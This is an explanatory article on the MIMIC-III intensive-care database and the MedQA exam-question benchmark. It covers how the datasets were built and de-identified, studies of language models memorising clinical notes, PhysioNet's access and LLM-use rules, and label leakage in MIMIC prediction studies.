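# MIMIC-III and MedQA: what two shared datasets can and cannot show about medical AI

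## What are MIMIC-III and MedQA, and what are they used for?

MIMIC-III is a database of de-identified medical records from intensive care patients at one hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, between 2001 and 2012. MedQA is a set of multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams and their practice tests in the United States, mainland China and Taiwan. Researchers have trained and tested much of medical AI on these two datasets, largely because they can get access to them. Hospitals seldom release detailed patient records, and before MedQA there was no large public set of exam questions for doctors.

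MIMIC-III and MedQA both originated at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Peter Szolovits, of its computer science laboratory, co-wrote both of the papers that introduced them.

### MIMIC-III

MIMIC stands for Medical Information Mart for Intensive Care, and MIMIC-III is its third version. The first MIMIC had patients from 1994 to 1996, and MIMIC-II had patients from 2001 to 2007, according to *Medical Information Mart for Intensive Care* (Rogers, Wang and Lu, 2021), a short review by staff of the US Food and Drug Administration.

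Hospital staff recorded the data in MIMIC-III during ordinary care, not specially for research. *MIMIC-III, a freely accessible critical care database* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2016) reports that a team at MIT's Laboratory for Computational Physiology downloaded the data from the bedside charting systems and the hospital's electronic records. For patients who died after going home, the team took the date of death from a federal file. The ethics boards of the hospital and of MIT waived individual consent because the project did not affect anyone's treatment and the team had removed identifying details.

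The database covers 38,597 adults (aged 16 or over) and 7,870 newborns. The adults had a median age of 65.8 years and typically spent about two days in intensive care and a week in hospital. Patients died before discharge in 11.5% of adult admissions. Heart disease is common among the adults. Two of the five adult units, coronary care and cardiac surgery recovery, account for a third of the stays, and circulatory diseases were the main diagnosis in 36.6% of cases. A hospital without a large cardiac surgery programme would have a different mix of patients.

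The paper's text mistakenly gives 53,423 as the number of adult hospital admissions. That is the number of intensive-care stays, as the paper's own table of patients shows. The table lists 49,785 admissions, a number the text also gives two sentences later. One admission can include several stays, since a patient may leave intensive care for an ordinary ward and come back. Rogers and colleagues repeated the error. It changes the hospital death rate, since 5,748 deaths are 11.5% of 49,785 admissions but only 10.8% of 53,423.

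The records are stored in 26 tables, which researchers join using three identifying numbers, one each for the patient, the hospital admission and the intensive-care stay. An average admission has 4,579 charted observations, such as heart rate or blood pressure, and 380 laboratory measurements. Nurses checked roughly one set of vital signs an hour. The tables also contain medication orders, billing codes for diagnoses and procedures, radiology reports, and free-text notes by doctors and nurses, including the discharge summary written at the end of a hospital stay.

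During the period MIMIC-III covers, the hospital changed its bedside charting software from a Philips system called CareVue to one called MetaVision. The MIT team merged most of the data from the two, but the systems recorded fluids so differently that fluid intake stayed in two separate tables. A researcher who reads only one table misses the fluid intake of every patient charted in the other system. In the release notes for version 1.4, Johnson, Pollard and Mark (2016, *MIMIC-III Clinical Database*) also report that some patients' data had gone missing in the changeover and that many text entries had been absent for MetaVision patients until then. Version 1.4, released in September 2016, is still the current one. Studies that predate it may have used somewhat different data from later ones.

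MIMIC-III is free, but users must apply for access through PhysioNet, an online repository run from MIT. Before release, the team removed names and other identifying details and shifted each patient's dates by a random amount, but the records are still detailed accounts of real illnesses. Applicants must complete a course on research with human subjects and sign a data use agreement that forbids any attempt to identify a patient. In 2016, Johnson and colleagues put the wait for access at a week or more. The wait has since grown, and in June 2026 PhysioNet warned of significant delays after staff changes (*2026 News*, 2026).

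The agreement also limits what researchers may do with the files afterwards. PhysioNet published the notice *Use of MIMIC Data with Large Language Models and Online Services* (2025) after many researchers had asked whether they could put MIMIC records into chatbots. A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on large amounts of text to continue it, which can then answer questions and follow instructions. Most of the strongest LLMs run on the computers of the companies that own them. PhysioNet replied that the agreement prohibits sharing the data with third parties, including through an online service. It strongly recommends models that run on the researcher's own machines, and tells anyone who uses a cloud service to make sure that the provider does not keep the data, train on it or let employees read it.

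PhysioNet has also blocked users in China, Russia, Iran and three other countries from certain controlled datasets since July 2025, under a US Department of Justice rule, according to its notice *Access Restrictions Under DOJ Data Security Program* (2025). The notice does not list the datasets.

### MIMIC-IV, the version for new work

The maintainers of MIMIC-III no longer recommend it for new studies. MIT's documentation calls it an older version, kept up for a short period so that researchers can move to MIMIC-IV. The current release of MIMIC-IV, version 3.1, covers patients at the same hospital from 2008 to 2022 (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2024, *MIMIC-IV*). It includes 94,458 intensive-care stays by 65,366 people. Because it also covers the emergency department, it includes 364,627 people in all, of whom 141,175 never became inpatients.

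MIMIC-IV differs from MIMIC-III in several ways that affect what a study can do. It has no CareVue records, because the hospital had stopped using that system for these patients. MIT's *What's new in MIMIC-IV?* explains that nurses now scan a barcode when they give a drug, so the database has the time of each dose as well as the order. Separate modules add clinical notes, emergency department records and chest X-rays for some of the same patients. MIMIC-IV also gives an approximate three-year period for each patient's care. MIMIC-III does not, so researchers using it cannot tell whether a patient was treated in 2002 or 2011, and cannot train a model on earlier patients and test it on later ones.

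MIMIC-III is still useful because, unlike its successor MIMIC-IV, it includes newborns and patients from before 2008. Researchers also need it to compare new methods with published MIMIC-III results.

### MedQA

*What Disease does this Patient Have?* (Jin, Pan and colleagues, 2020) introduced MedQA as a harder test for question-answering programs than the school-level quizzes then in use. The dataset contains 12,723 questions in English, 34,251 in simplified Chinese from the mainland, and 14,123 in traditional Chinese from Taiwan. The English questions come from three exam-preparation websites and follow the style of the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE), which doctors must pass to practise in that country. The Taiwanese questions come from the official exam site. The dataset includes both real and mock exam questions, all free to read online.

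The team then deleted one wrong option at random from each English and mainland Chinese question to stay within the fair-use rules of US copyright law. This leaves four options instead of five and raises the expected score for blind guessing from 20% to 25%. Because of the mock questions and the missing option, a percentage on MedQA is not a USMLE result and can't be directly interpreted as a pass or a fail.

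The team split the questions at random into three parts. A model learns from the training set, which has 80% of the questions. Its developers use the development set (10%) to choose between versions of the model, and the test set (10%, or 1,273 questions in English) only to measure performance. They keep the test questions out of training because a model can do well on questions it has already seen just by storing the answers. The answer recorded as correct for each example is its label. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with labels that different groups use to score and compare their models.

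In a sample of 100 English questions from MedQA, 98 described a patient and then asked for a diagnosis, treatment, test or mechanism. Only 25 of 100 mainland Chinese questions did so, and the rest asked for a single fact. Scores in different languages are therefore not comparable, even for the same model.

The first systems that Jin and colleagues tried searched 18 medical textbooks for passages that matched the words of the question, then used a language model to read the passages and choose an option. The best of them scored 36.7% on the English test set. A plain keyword search, which used no language model and picked the option that best matched the textbooks, scored 36.1%. The gap is about eight questions out of 1,273, which could easily be due to chance.

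To find out why, two doctors read the 25 passages that the search had ranked highest for each of 100 sampled questions. For 68 of the questions, they found nothing useful. Medical experts had judged that the textbooks held enough to answer 88% of the English questions, but the search often missed the relevant passages because a case history mentions many common symptoms, each of which matches many pages.

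In Chinese, the best scores were 42.0% on the traditional-character questions from Taiwan and 70.1% on the simplified-character questions from the mainland. The paper's introduction swaps these two scores, but its abstract and results tables agree with each other. Jin and colleagues gave no human score for comparison because examinees vary so much, from weak students who fail to the best students, who earn almost full marks.

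### One stay and one question

Johnson and colleagues illustrate MIMIC-III with a chart of a single stay in the medical intensive care unit, and Jin and colleagues open their MedQA paper with an example question about a young man in an urgent care clinic.

| | A stay in MIMIC-III | A question in MedQA |
|---|---|---|
| Patient | A real patient undergoing chemotherapy | A 27-year-old man in an exam case, with three days of pain on urinating |
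| Findings | Fever with too few white blood cells, anaemia, too few platelets | Unprotected sex on a recent trip; white blood cells in the urine; a negative urine culture |
| Form | Readings over time, among them blood pressure, blood oxygen and a score for consciousness | One paragraph with every relevant finding already in it |
| What is asked | Nothing, until a researcher chooses something to predict | The most likely cause of the symptoms |
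| Answer | Whatever the record shows to have happened next | *Chlamydia trachomatis*; the wrong options are lupus, tuberculosis and the syphilis bacterium |

In the exam case, much of the doctor's work is already done. Someone has asked about the trip, ordered the urine tests and written down the results that matter. A few details are meant to mislead (the man's mother has rheumatoid arthritis, which makes lupus seem a little more likely), but the case contains enough information to identify the one correct option. In the intensive-care record, no one has sorted the relevant readings from the thousands of others, and some are missing because nobody took them. The record also contains what the doctors decided to do, which partly determines the patient's later condition.

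### Four uses

Researchers use the datasets in four main ways, and they use MIMIC for more of these than MedQA. It is hard to measure how widely either dataset is used. Foehringer Merchant reports in a 2026 MIT News article that more than 15,000 scientific publications cited PhysioNet in the previous year, but that figure covers the hundreds of databases on the site, including MIMIC. The same article quotes Vivek Natarajan, a researcher at Google DeepMind, who says of PhysioNet and MIMIC that "it's still the standard right now". Natarajan has published several papers that rely on PhysioNet's data, so his view may not be representative.

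**Text for training language models.** Clinical notes are full of abbreviations and clipped phrases that rarely occur in books or on the web. In *Publicly Available Clinical BERT Embeddings*, Alsentzer, Murphy and colleagues (2019) took BERT, a language model that Google had trained on general text, and trained it further on the roughly two million notes in MIMIC-III. They did the same with BioBERT, a version of BERT already trained on biomedical research articles. In one of their tests, the model had to identify the logical relationship between two medical sentences. Plain BERT got 77.6% right, BioBERT 80.8%, and BioBERT with the MIMIC notes added 82.7%.

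The notes helped, but less than the research articles had. However, two of the five tasks in the paper also used MIMIC notes, and the team did not remove those notes from the training text. They expected the effect to be negligible because so few notes were involved, but did not measure it.

Many later models were also trained on MIMIC notes. *BioClinical ModernBERT*, a 2025 paper introducing a newer model of this type, criticizes earlier clinical models because they "rely almost exclusively on MIMIC-III". For *The Word and the Way* (2026), researchers used an LLM to translate 330,485 discharge summaries from MIMIC-IV into German to train a German medical model. Any peculiarities in how one Boston hospital writes its notes carry over into this training text.

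In outcome prediction, a model uses the measurements in a patient's record to estimate the chance of a later event, such as death or readmission. The usual score is the AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). For predictions of death, the AUROC is the chance that the model gave a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.0.

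In *Evaluating Pretrained Language Semantics for Structured EHR Prediction Tasks* (2026), a standard method built from many small decision trees reached an AUROC of 0.817 for predicting death in intensive care on MIMIC-IV, and a neural network reached 0.866. This means the network gave the higher risk to the patient who died in about 87 of every 100 pairs of one patient who died and one who survived. The score does not give the share of alarms that would be false, which also depends on how rare death is and where the hospital sets the alarm threshold.

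A model's score on a MIMIC-IV test set does not show how it would do at another hospital, because the test data come from the same hospital as the rest of MIMIC-IV, with the same laboratory, charting software and treatment habits. External validation means testing a model on patients from a place that supplied none of its training data. Training a model on MIMIC-III and testing it on MIMIC-IV does not qualify, since both datasets come from Beth Israel Deaconess and their years overlap from 2008 to 2012.

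Researchers also turn MIMIC records into benchmarks by attaching questions or labels to them. MIMIC-IV-Ext-CPT, which is listed on PhysioNet, pairs clinical notes with the codes American hospitals use to bill for procedures, and a model must supply the codes from the note. Such tests use notes that doctors wrote for each other, so they are closer to hospital work than exam questions are, but someone must still decide which answers are right. In this benchmark the billing codes are the answer key, so a model that gives a different code may have misread the note or found a billing error.

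MedQA is mostly used to score models. A model reads each question and picks an option, and its score is the share of questions it gets right. Anyone can download the questions without taking a course, signing an agreement or joining a waiting list, and no privacy rule stops researchers from sending them to a company's model over the internet. This makes MedQA much easier to run on a commercial LLM than any test built on MIMIC records. The first score was 36.7%, and later models have scored near the top of the scale.

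Di Jin and Wei-Hung Weng worked on both the model trained on MIMIC-III notes and the MedQA paper, and that model was among the first systems they scored on MedQA. It got 32.4% of the English test questions right, compared with 34.3% for plain BERT, the model it had started from. The difference is about 24 questions, too few to show that the notes did harm, but training on two million intensive care notes gave the model no visible advantage in a medical exam.

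## What does de-identification change in MIMIC-III, and does it protect patients?

HIPAA, the US federal health privacy law, generally bars hospitals from giving outside researchers records that contain protected health information (PHI), the details that can show who a patient is. Once someone has removed those details, HIPAA no longer covers the record. To meet this standard, a hospital can either have an expert certify that the risk of identifying anyone is minimal or remove eighteen listed kinds of identifier. The MIT team that built MIMIC-III used the second method.

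De-identification works well against someone who looks through the files for names. It also removes information that a medical model could have used, most importantly the year of treatment, and it does not stop a language model from memorizing and repeating parts of the notes.

### How the team removed the identifiers

The eighteen identifiers include names, street addresses, telephone numbers, email addresses, medical record numbers and facial photographs. Most have their own column in the tables of a hospital database, so they are easy to find and remove.

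Dates are on the list too, although HIPAA allows a hospital to keep the year. A record of intensive care without any times would be almost useless, so the team used date shifting, which moved all of one patient's dates into the future by the same random amount. Every stay in MIMIC-III now falls between 2100 and 2200. Johnson and colleagues explain that the shift preserves the time of day, the day of the week and roughly the season.

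HIPAA also treats any age above 89 as an identifier, because so few people live that long that they are easier to pick out. The team shifted these patients' dates of birth, so they appear in the database as more than 300 years old. A researcher who overlooks this will get the wrong average age. For example, nine patients aged 70 and one listed as 300 have a mean age of 93. The data also don't show whether one of these patients was 90 or 102, so a model trained on them can't use that difference.

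The notes were harder to de-identify because a name can appear anywhere in a sentence. The team used software that looked up words in large dictionaries and searched for patterns, such as the sequence of digits in a telephone number. The software replaced each patient name it found with a bracketed placeholder for a first or last name.

Many surnames are also ordinary words, so such a search damages the medical text if it deletes every match and leaves real names behind if it is too cautious. In *Does BERT Pretrained on Clinical Notes Reveal Sensitive Data?*, Lehman, Jain and colleagues (2021) put invented names back into the MIMIC-III notes and counted about 48,000 places where a word such as "young" matched a patient's new name but was not a name.

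Lehman and colleagues judged that the MIT team had removed almost all PHI. PhysioNet does not assume the removal was perfect, so its licence requires users who find anything that might identify a person or an institution to promptly report where it is.

MIMIC-III also had a date error before version 1.4. According to the release notes by Johnson and colleagues, dates in the clinical notes still used the shift from the older MIMIC-II, with years between 2500 and 3500. The tables used a different shift, so researchers could not match a date in a note to the same date in the tables.

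### What the shifted dates keep and lose

Take two invented patients. Patient A enters hospital twice, 18 days apart. Patient B enters once, on the same day as A's first admission.

| | Real date | Date in the database |
|---|---|---|
| Patient A, first admission | Tuesday 4 March 2008 | Tuesday 3 March 2150 |
| Patient A, second admission | Saturday 22 March 2008 | Saturday 21 March 2150 |
| Patient B, only admission | Tuesday 4 March 2008 | Tuesday 7 March 2119 |

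A's two admissions are still 18 days apart, so a researcher can study readmission within 30 days, length of stay, or how blood pressure changed in the hour after a drug. But B now seems to have come 31 years before A. Nobody can tell from the database that the two arrived on the same day, or which of any two patients came first.

MIMIC-III shifts each patient's dates by a different random amount, so a researcher cannot count how many patients were in the unit on a given night or test whether care was worse when the unit was full. An infection that spread from bed to bed would look like unrelated cases scattered over a century.

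The loss of the calendar year affects almost every model, because intensive care changed between 2001 and 2012. The sepsis drug drotrecogin alfa, for example, came onto the US market in 2001, and its maker withdrew it in 2011. In MIMIC-III, a patient who got the drug and a similar patient who did not may differ only in the year of admission. A model cannot use the year, so it may link the difference in treatment to the patients' blood tests instead. The hospital's switch from CareVue to MetaVision still separates earlier stays from later ones, but it does not give a year.

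De-identification also removes place names, so a note no longer names the town a patient visited before falling ill, or the nursing home that a patient with a resistant infection came from. The placeholders also make the text slightly unnatural, and a hospital that uses a model trained on MIMIC-III notes will give it notes with real names and dates instead. For patients' names, this difference probably matters little, since Lehman and colleagues found a patient's last name in only 0.3% of sentences.

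Like MIMIC-III, MIMIC-IV shifts each patient's dates by a random amount, but it also includes enough information to recover the approximate real dates. Its table of patients gives each patient one marker year in the shifted calendar and the real three-year period in which that year fell. If the marker year is 2150 and the period is 2011 to 2013, an admission dated 2150 took place between 2011 and 2013, and one dated 2153 took place three years later, between 2014 and 2016. Researchers can therefore test a model on later patients than those it was trained on, but they can't put two patients from the same period in order. MIMIC-IV also lists everyone over 89 as 91, whereas MIMIC-III gives them ages of about 300.

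### Can a language model repeat the notes?

When the MIT team designed this procedure, they worried mainly about a person reading the files. Researchers have since trained LLMs on the notes and shared the models. A model that has memorised parts of its training text can reproduce them for someone who has never had access to MIMIC-III.

In *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2025) measured how often it happens. They gave each model the first 50 tokens (words or pieces of words) of a document from its training data and let it write up to 500 more. They then checked whether the output contained at least 30 consecutive tokens that matched the original. Thirty tokens are roughly twenty words, so an accidental match is unlikely.

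One of the models, Me-LLaMA-13B, is a version of Llama 2, a general LLM from Meta, trained further on medical literature and on the notes in MIMIC-III, MIMIC-IV and a related set of chest X-ray records. Given the opening of a MIMIC-III note, Me-LLaMA-13B reproduced a 30-token run in 15.32% of cases, compared with 0.10% for Llama 2 without the extra training. For 50-token runs, the figures were 5.41% and 0.02%.

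Model size cannot explain much of the gap. The comparison is slightly unfair, because the Llama 2 version tested was smaller and larger models memorise more. But Me-LLaMA-13B was less than twice its size and reproduced runs about 150 times as often. Elsewhere in the study, a version of the medical model Meditron that was ten times larger memorised only about twice as much.

It is less clear what the 15% consists of. Li and colleagues read 400 of the 50-token runs that Meditron had reproduced from a collection of clinical guidelines, and 192 of them were the same website disclaimer. They report no similar hand count for MIMIC-III, but hospital notes also contain many standard headings and stock phrases, so some unknown part of the 15% is probably boilerplate rather than text about a particular patient. Llama 2's low score does not rule this out, because Llama 2 would not have learned those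 phrases from MIMIC-III.

Further training does not reliably remove what a model has stored. Li and colleagues trained Meditron on exam questions and then tested it again on the guidelines. Of the passages it could reproduce from 500-token prompts before or after this training, it could reproduce 87% both times.

### When nobody removes the identifiers

In the same study, Li and colleagues also experimented on records that still had their identifiers. They fine-tuned Llama 3, which means they trained it further, to list a patient's diagnoses. For this they used 10,000 records of patients whom the Yale New Haven Health System had admitted through its emergency departments between 2014 and 2024.

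After training, the model's first diagnosis was right for 54.8% of test patients, up from 48.6%. But across 10,000 outputs, one for each training record, the model also produced 3,192 items of PHI that appeared in the patient's own record. Of these, 2,212 were dates or ages, 901 were names and 79 were locations.

Li and colleagues do not say how many of the 901 names belonged to patients. Their definition of PHI was broader than HIPAA's and included the names of doctors and hospitals, and the example of a name in their paper is a doctor who signed a report. They also give no count in the main text for the model before fine-tuning, which matters because a model can sometimes match a record without having memorised it. With 500-token prompts, Llama 3 reproduced a 30-token run in 7.24% of cases before it was trained on any Yale data, perhaps because records contain repeated text, and in 28.17%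 after fine-tuning. With 50-token prompts, the rate rose from zero to 2.29%.

However, Li and colleagues did not simulate an attacker, and they say future work should examine the worst case. Someone trying to recover names might get more of them than these tests did.

Li and colleagues also read 200 outputs that overlapped substantially with the original records, to see what their PHI-detection software had missed. They found 30 more items of PHI and 98 other sensitive details, including histories of alcohol or drug use, family relationships, laboratory findings and medications. They conclude that automatic de-identification may not be enough. The 30 missed items are weaker evidence for this than they first appear, because 23 of them were the patient's sex, which is not on HIPAA's list of eighteen identifiers. The 98 other details are more worrying, because a hospital could remove all eighteen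 identifiers and still leave in every note about a patient's drinking, which it must do to keep the records medically useful.

Developers can reduce memorisation by ending training sooner, but if they stop at the most accurate version, the model will still have memorised some of the records. In Med-Llama-3, a related medical model, memorisation was already rising sharply by the third or fourth pass through the Yale records, while diagnostic accuracy kept improving until the seventh. The memorisation rate was 7.53% at the seventh pass and 11.61% at the tenth.

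### Memorised exam options

Li and colleagues ran a similar test on exam questions, which contain no patient records. They took questions that the models had been fine-tuned on, removed one answer option from each, and asked the models to supply it. They report that the models reproduced 14% to 21% of the missing options.

That range leaves out the lower results in their table. On MedQA, Med-Llama-3 gave back 15.02% of the options and a fine-tuned version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B 18.76%, but Me-LLaMA-13B gave back only 7.18% and the smaller Meditron 7.30%. The 21% comes from Llama 3 on MedMCQA, another set of medical exam questions.

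A model that knows some medicine can also guess a missing option. If the other three are lupus, tuberculosis and syphilis, chlamydia is a reasonable fourth. Before fine-tuning, gpt-oss-20B supplied 14.15% of the missing MedQA options, and Llama 3, the base of Med-Llama-3, supplied 6.45%. These figures rose by about five and nine percentage points after fine-tuning, and the increases are better evidence of memorisation than the totals. The test also used training questions, so it does not show whether a model has memorised the questions that determine its exam score.

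### Looking for patients' names

Four years earlier, Lehman and colleagues had asked a narrower question, whether an outsider could find out a named patient's illnesses from a published BERT model that a hospital had trained on notes still containing names. Because MIMIC-III has no real names, they replaced the name placeholders with random names from US government lists and trained BERT on the result. Of the 46,520 patients, 27,906 had their assigned name in at least one note.

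The simplest attack gave the model a sentence like "Mr. John Doe is a patient with", followed by a blank, and ranked the possible illnesses by the model's score for how well each one fitted. For the diagnoses in the billing codes, the AUROC was 0.614, somewhat better than guessing. Ranking the illnesses by how common they are in the database, without using the name, would have scored 0.926. The model was therefore less useful for learning about a given patient than a list of diagnoses ordered by frequency.

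Testing only whether a particular name was in the model's training data did no better. The AUROC was 0.508, compared with 0.498 for ordinary BERT, which was not trained on the notes. Lehman and colleagues then made the task easier by putting the patient's name in front of every sentence before training, but the first attack's score rose only from 0.614 to 0.616.

A less reassuring result came from text that the model generated. In that text, 23.5% of the sentences that contained a patient's name also contained one of that patient's real conditions, compared with 12.2% for ordinary BERT. The researchers called this result inconclusive because they could not tell whether the model had stored facts about individuals or had only learned which conditions are common in intensive care.

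These findings are much milder than those of Li and colleagues, for several reasons. Names are rare in MIMIC-III notes, so the model had few chances to connect a name with an illness. BERT learns by filling in missing words, while LLMs such as Llama learn by continuing a text, which is what Li and colleagues asked their models to do with training documents. BERT is also much smaller, with about 110 million adjustable numbers in its standard version against 13 billion in Me-LLaMA-13B. Repeating twenty words of a note is also easier than linking a name to a disease, so a model may manage only the first.

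Lehman and colleagues advised researchers to release only models trained on fully de-identified notes. They described their attacks as simple and expected larger models to leak more.

### Repeating a note is different from identifying a patient

When Me-LLaMA-13B repeats part of a MIMIC-III note, it repeats the placeholders too. A reader might learn that a man in his sixties bled after heart surgery, but not who he was. The Yale model could produce names because the Yale records contained them. MIMIC-III should contain almost none, and this is the strongest evidence that de-identification protects the patients.

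To identify someone, a reader would need to know something about the person already. For example, a colleague of patient A in the table above might remember that A went into hospital on a Tuesday in early March, came home, and went back on a Saturday 18 days after the first admission. The colleague could search for that pattern because date shifting preserves all of it. If they also knew A's approximate age and type of operation, only a few records might fit. The preserved intervals that make this search possible also let researchers study readmissions.

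Someone with access to the files could try to identify patients without an LLM, but that would break the data use agreement. An LLM adds a different risk because it can expose the text to people who never took the required course or signed the agreement. That breaks the conditions under which the hospital shared the records, even if no patient is identified.

### Rules for models and online services

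Under PhysioNet's *Guidelines for creating datasets and models from MIMIC* (2024), researchers should treat any dataset or model derived from MIMIC as containing sensitive information and, if they share it, do so on PhysioNet under the same agreement as the original data. Earlier practice was looser. The 2019 BERT model trained on MIMIC-III notes was released publicly, and Lehman and colleagues observed in 2021 that researchers typically shared such models without asking users to complete any training.

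PhysioNet has also become more cautious about sending MIMIC text to commercial AI services. In *Responsible use of MIMIC data with online services like GPT* (2023), it told researchers not to use ChatGPT or send data directly to OpenAI. It suggested alternatives, including Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service if researchers opted out of having Microsoft staff review the data.

In the 2025 notice that replaced this advice, PhysioNet says that it cannot verify what any outside company does with data and does not recommend a specific platform. It warns that even a service that promises not to keep data may store text briefly in logs or temporary files, and it tells researchers not to use a service whose practices they cannot fully verify.

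The notice is somewhat inconsistent because it prohibits sending the data to third parties, then sets conditions for researchers who do. Running a model locally, as PhysioNet recommends, avoids sending the data out but rules out most of the strongest LLMs.

### Limits by country

The country restrictions come from a US national security rule, the Department of Justice's *Preventing Access to US Sensitive Personal Data and Government Related Data* (2025), which took effect on 8 April 2025. They apply regardless of how well the MIT team removed the names. The department argued that hostile governments could use Americans' personal data for blackmail and espionage, and that AI makes such data easier to exploit.

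PhysioNet's list includes China (counting Hong Kong and Macau), Russia, Iran, Cuba, North Korea and Venezuela. The block covers people who connect from those places or belong to institutions there, and anyone else the rule classes as a "covered person", wherever they are. PhysioNet has not said whether MIMIC-III is among the blocked datasets.

MIMIC-III seems large enough to qualify. L&E Global, an alliance of law firms, gives the threshold for health data as more than 10,000 US persons, and MIMIC-III has over 46,000 patients. Georgia Tech's legal office points out that the rule has no exception for de-identified or anonymised data, so records that HIPAA no longer covers can still fall under it.

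The rule may not apply to MIMIC-III, because it exempts transactions carried out under a US government grant, and grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) helped to pay for the dataset. PhysioNet's notice does not address the legal question of whether this exemption covers a download by a researcher abroad. Separately, the NIH has barred institutions in the same six countries from its controlled-access repositories since 4 April 2025, according to its *Implementation Update*.

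The Justice Department's rule was still in the Electronic Code of Federal Regulations in July 2026, and PhysioNet had not announced any change to its country limits or its advice on LLMs by early November.

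## Why can a model look better on MIMIC-III than it is?

A model trained on MIMIC-III can score well for reasons that would not help a doctor. The most serious is that researchers often give the model parts of the record that hospital staff wrote after they knew how the stay had ended. Less obviously, the pattern of tests in a record reflects what the doctors already suspected, and the choice of which patients to study can change a score by more than a better model would. These problems arise within the dataset, before anyone tries the model in another hospital.

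### Codes written for billing

The hospital bills for treatment using diagnosis codes from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), which coders usually assign after the patient has left. The codes in MIMIC have no times attached, so a researcher cannot tell from them whether the doctors made a diagnosis on the first day or the last.

The codes also record patients' conditions imperfectly. *Challenges and Recommendations for Electronic Health Records Data Extraction and Preparation*, a tutorial on building prediction models from hospital records, warns that coders may leave out real conditions or list a disease that doctors only considered. For MIMIC-III, *Experimental Evaluation and Development of a Silver-Standard* (2020) compared the codes with diagnoses that a text-reading program found in the discharge summaries. Some common codes appeared to be underused by up to 35%, especially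 those for conditions unlikely to be the main reason for intensive care. The true shortfall may be smaller, because the program could also pick up past illnesses, which coders are supposed to leave out. Even so, a study that takes its labels from these codes will count some patients as free of a disease they had.

### Predicting a death from codes written after it

Label leakage means giving a model information that became known only after, or because of, the outcome it is meant to predict. Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, give the example of a patient who arrives with unexplained abdominal pain. Doctors diagnose appendicitis, and several days later the patient goes into septic shock, has a cardiac arrest and dies. On the first day, the record shows only the pain, but the final list of codes includes the cardiac arrest. A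 model given the final list can easily "predict" the death, but by then the prediction is useless.

Ramadan and colleagues trained three standard types of model on MIMIC-IV to predict death in hospital, using only the diagnosis codes from the same admission. They deliberately left out blood pressure, blood tests and drugs. The data covered 422,534 admissions, and 8,417 (2.0%) ended in death. On admissions kept out of training, the models' AUROCs were between 0.971 and 0.976, higher than those of published models that used many more inputs from the same database.

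The models got their scores by relying on codes that included cardiac arrest, brain death, palliative care and an order not to resuscitate. One model also relied heavily on a code for a scratched cornea. The researchers suggest that staff are more likely to record such a minor injury when the patient has nothing worse, so the code may be a sign of low risk.

The experiment does not show how much of the 0.97 is leakage. The data covered the whole hospital, where most patients are in little danger, and it is fairly easy to tell a routine admission from a dying patient. The study did not include a model limited to what doctors knew on the first day, which would have been a useful comparison.

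Ramadan and colleagues also checked how common the practice is. In November 2024, they searched Google Scholar for prediction studies on MIMIC, ranked them by citations per year, and took the top 50 each for MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV. Of these 100 studies, 92 predicted something that happened during the same admission, and 37 of the 92 (40.2%) used ICD codes as inputs, which the documentation for both databases warns against.

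Some of the 37 results may still be useful. Some codes describe long-standing conditions, such as diabetes, that the doctors would have known about when the patient arrived, and a model with many other inputs may hardly use the codes. The review counted the papers that used the codes but did not measure how much they affected each paper's results.

Some hospital datasets mark which diagnoses were present on admission, but coders add that mark after they have assigned the codes, so it has the same problem. Ramadan and colleagues recommend that researchers go by the time each item entered the hospital's computer system. MIMIC has no such times for diagnoses, so the safest option is to use only codes from a patient's earlier admissions.

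Leaks can come from other parts of the record too. *Variable-aware representation, not relation typing, explains the performance of an event-graph model* (2026) reports that the same team's earlier model of death in intensive care had used each patient's total length of stay. Nobody knows that number until the patient leaves or dies, and in the team's data longer stays went with more deaths. The team removed it and the diagnosis codes, and replaced all its earlier results.

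### Tests that a doctor chose to order

Intensive care doctors do not run every test on every patient. They are more likely to measure lactate, for example, when they fear that a patient's organs are not getting enough oxygen. Whether a test was done is therefore information about the patient, whatever the result. Researchers call this informative missingness.

Sharafoddini, Dubin and colleagues (2019), in *A New Insight Into Missing Data in Intensive Care Unit Patient Profiles*, measured how well missing laboratory tests predict death among adults in MIMIC-III. For 36 common tests, they recorded whether each patient had had the test on a given day. A simple model given only this record, without the results, predicted death within 30 days of leaving intensive care with an AUROC of 0.68. Adding the record to models that already had the results raised the AUROC by at most 0.043. Sicker patients,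 by a standard severity score, had fewer missing tests.

A model that uses test orders gets some of its accuracy from the doctor's judgement. If it raises an alarm partly because a doctor ordered a lactate test, the alarm gives that doctor little new information. The order would also stop being a useful signal if the hospital began to run the test on everyone. Using the order is not label leakage, because the doctor has already ordered the test when the model makes its prediction.

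Singh, Sato and Ohkuma (2021), in *On Missingness Features in Machine Learning Models for Critical Care*, tested how useful the signal would be in practice, using 48,336 intensive care records, some of them from MIMIC-II. When their models used data from complete stays, information about missing tests improved the AUROC by between 1.2% and 7.7%, depending on the outcome. This advantage disappeared when they simulated a live warning system for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, that made a new prediction every hour at a hospital that had supplied no training data. In that test, the model without the missingness information did slightly better, by 0.9%. The model with it detected sepsis earlier but raised more false alarms.

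Keeping only patients with complete records to avoid the problem changes who is in the study. Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (*Hidden in plain sight*, 2014) examined the records of 10,000 patients who received anaesthetic care at three New York hospitals. Patients whose illness was a constant threat to life had laboratory results on about five times as many days as healthy patients. A study that requires plenty of data will therefore tend to select sicker patients.

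### Which patients, and how much of the stay

Many papers describe their task as predicting mortality on MIMIC, but they differ in the patients they include, the hours of data they use and the deaths they count. In *Reproducibility in critical care* (2017), Johnson, Pollard and Mark tried to rebuild the patient groups for 38 experiments in 28 published studies. They followed the descriptions in the papers and did not contact the original teams. Johnson and Pollard had led the paper introducing MIMIC-III, so they knew the data very well.

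"Reproducibility in critical care: a mortality prediction case study" (2017) tried to recreate the patient groups used in 28 published studies. In half of the experiments, the recreated group was at least 25% larger or smaller than the published one. In the worst case, a study had reported 10,202 patients and the recreated group had 21,969. Papers often left out details such as the minimum length of stay or whether a patient's second stay counted. Only three of the 28 came with public code.

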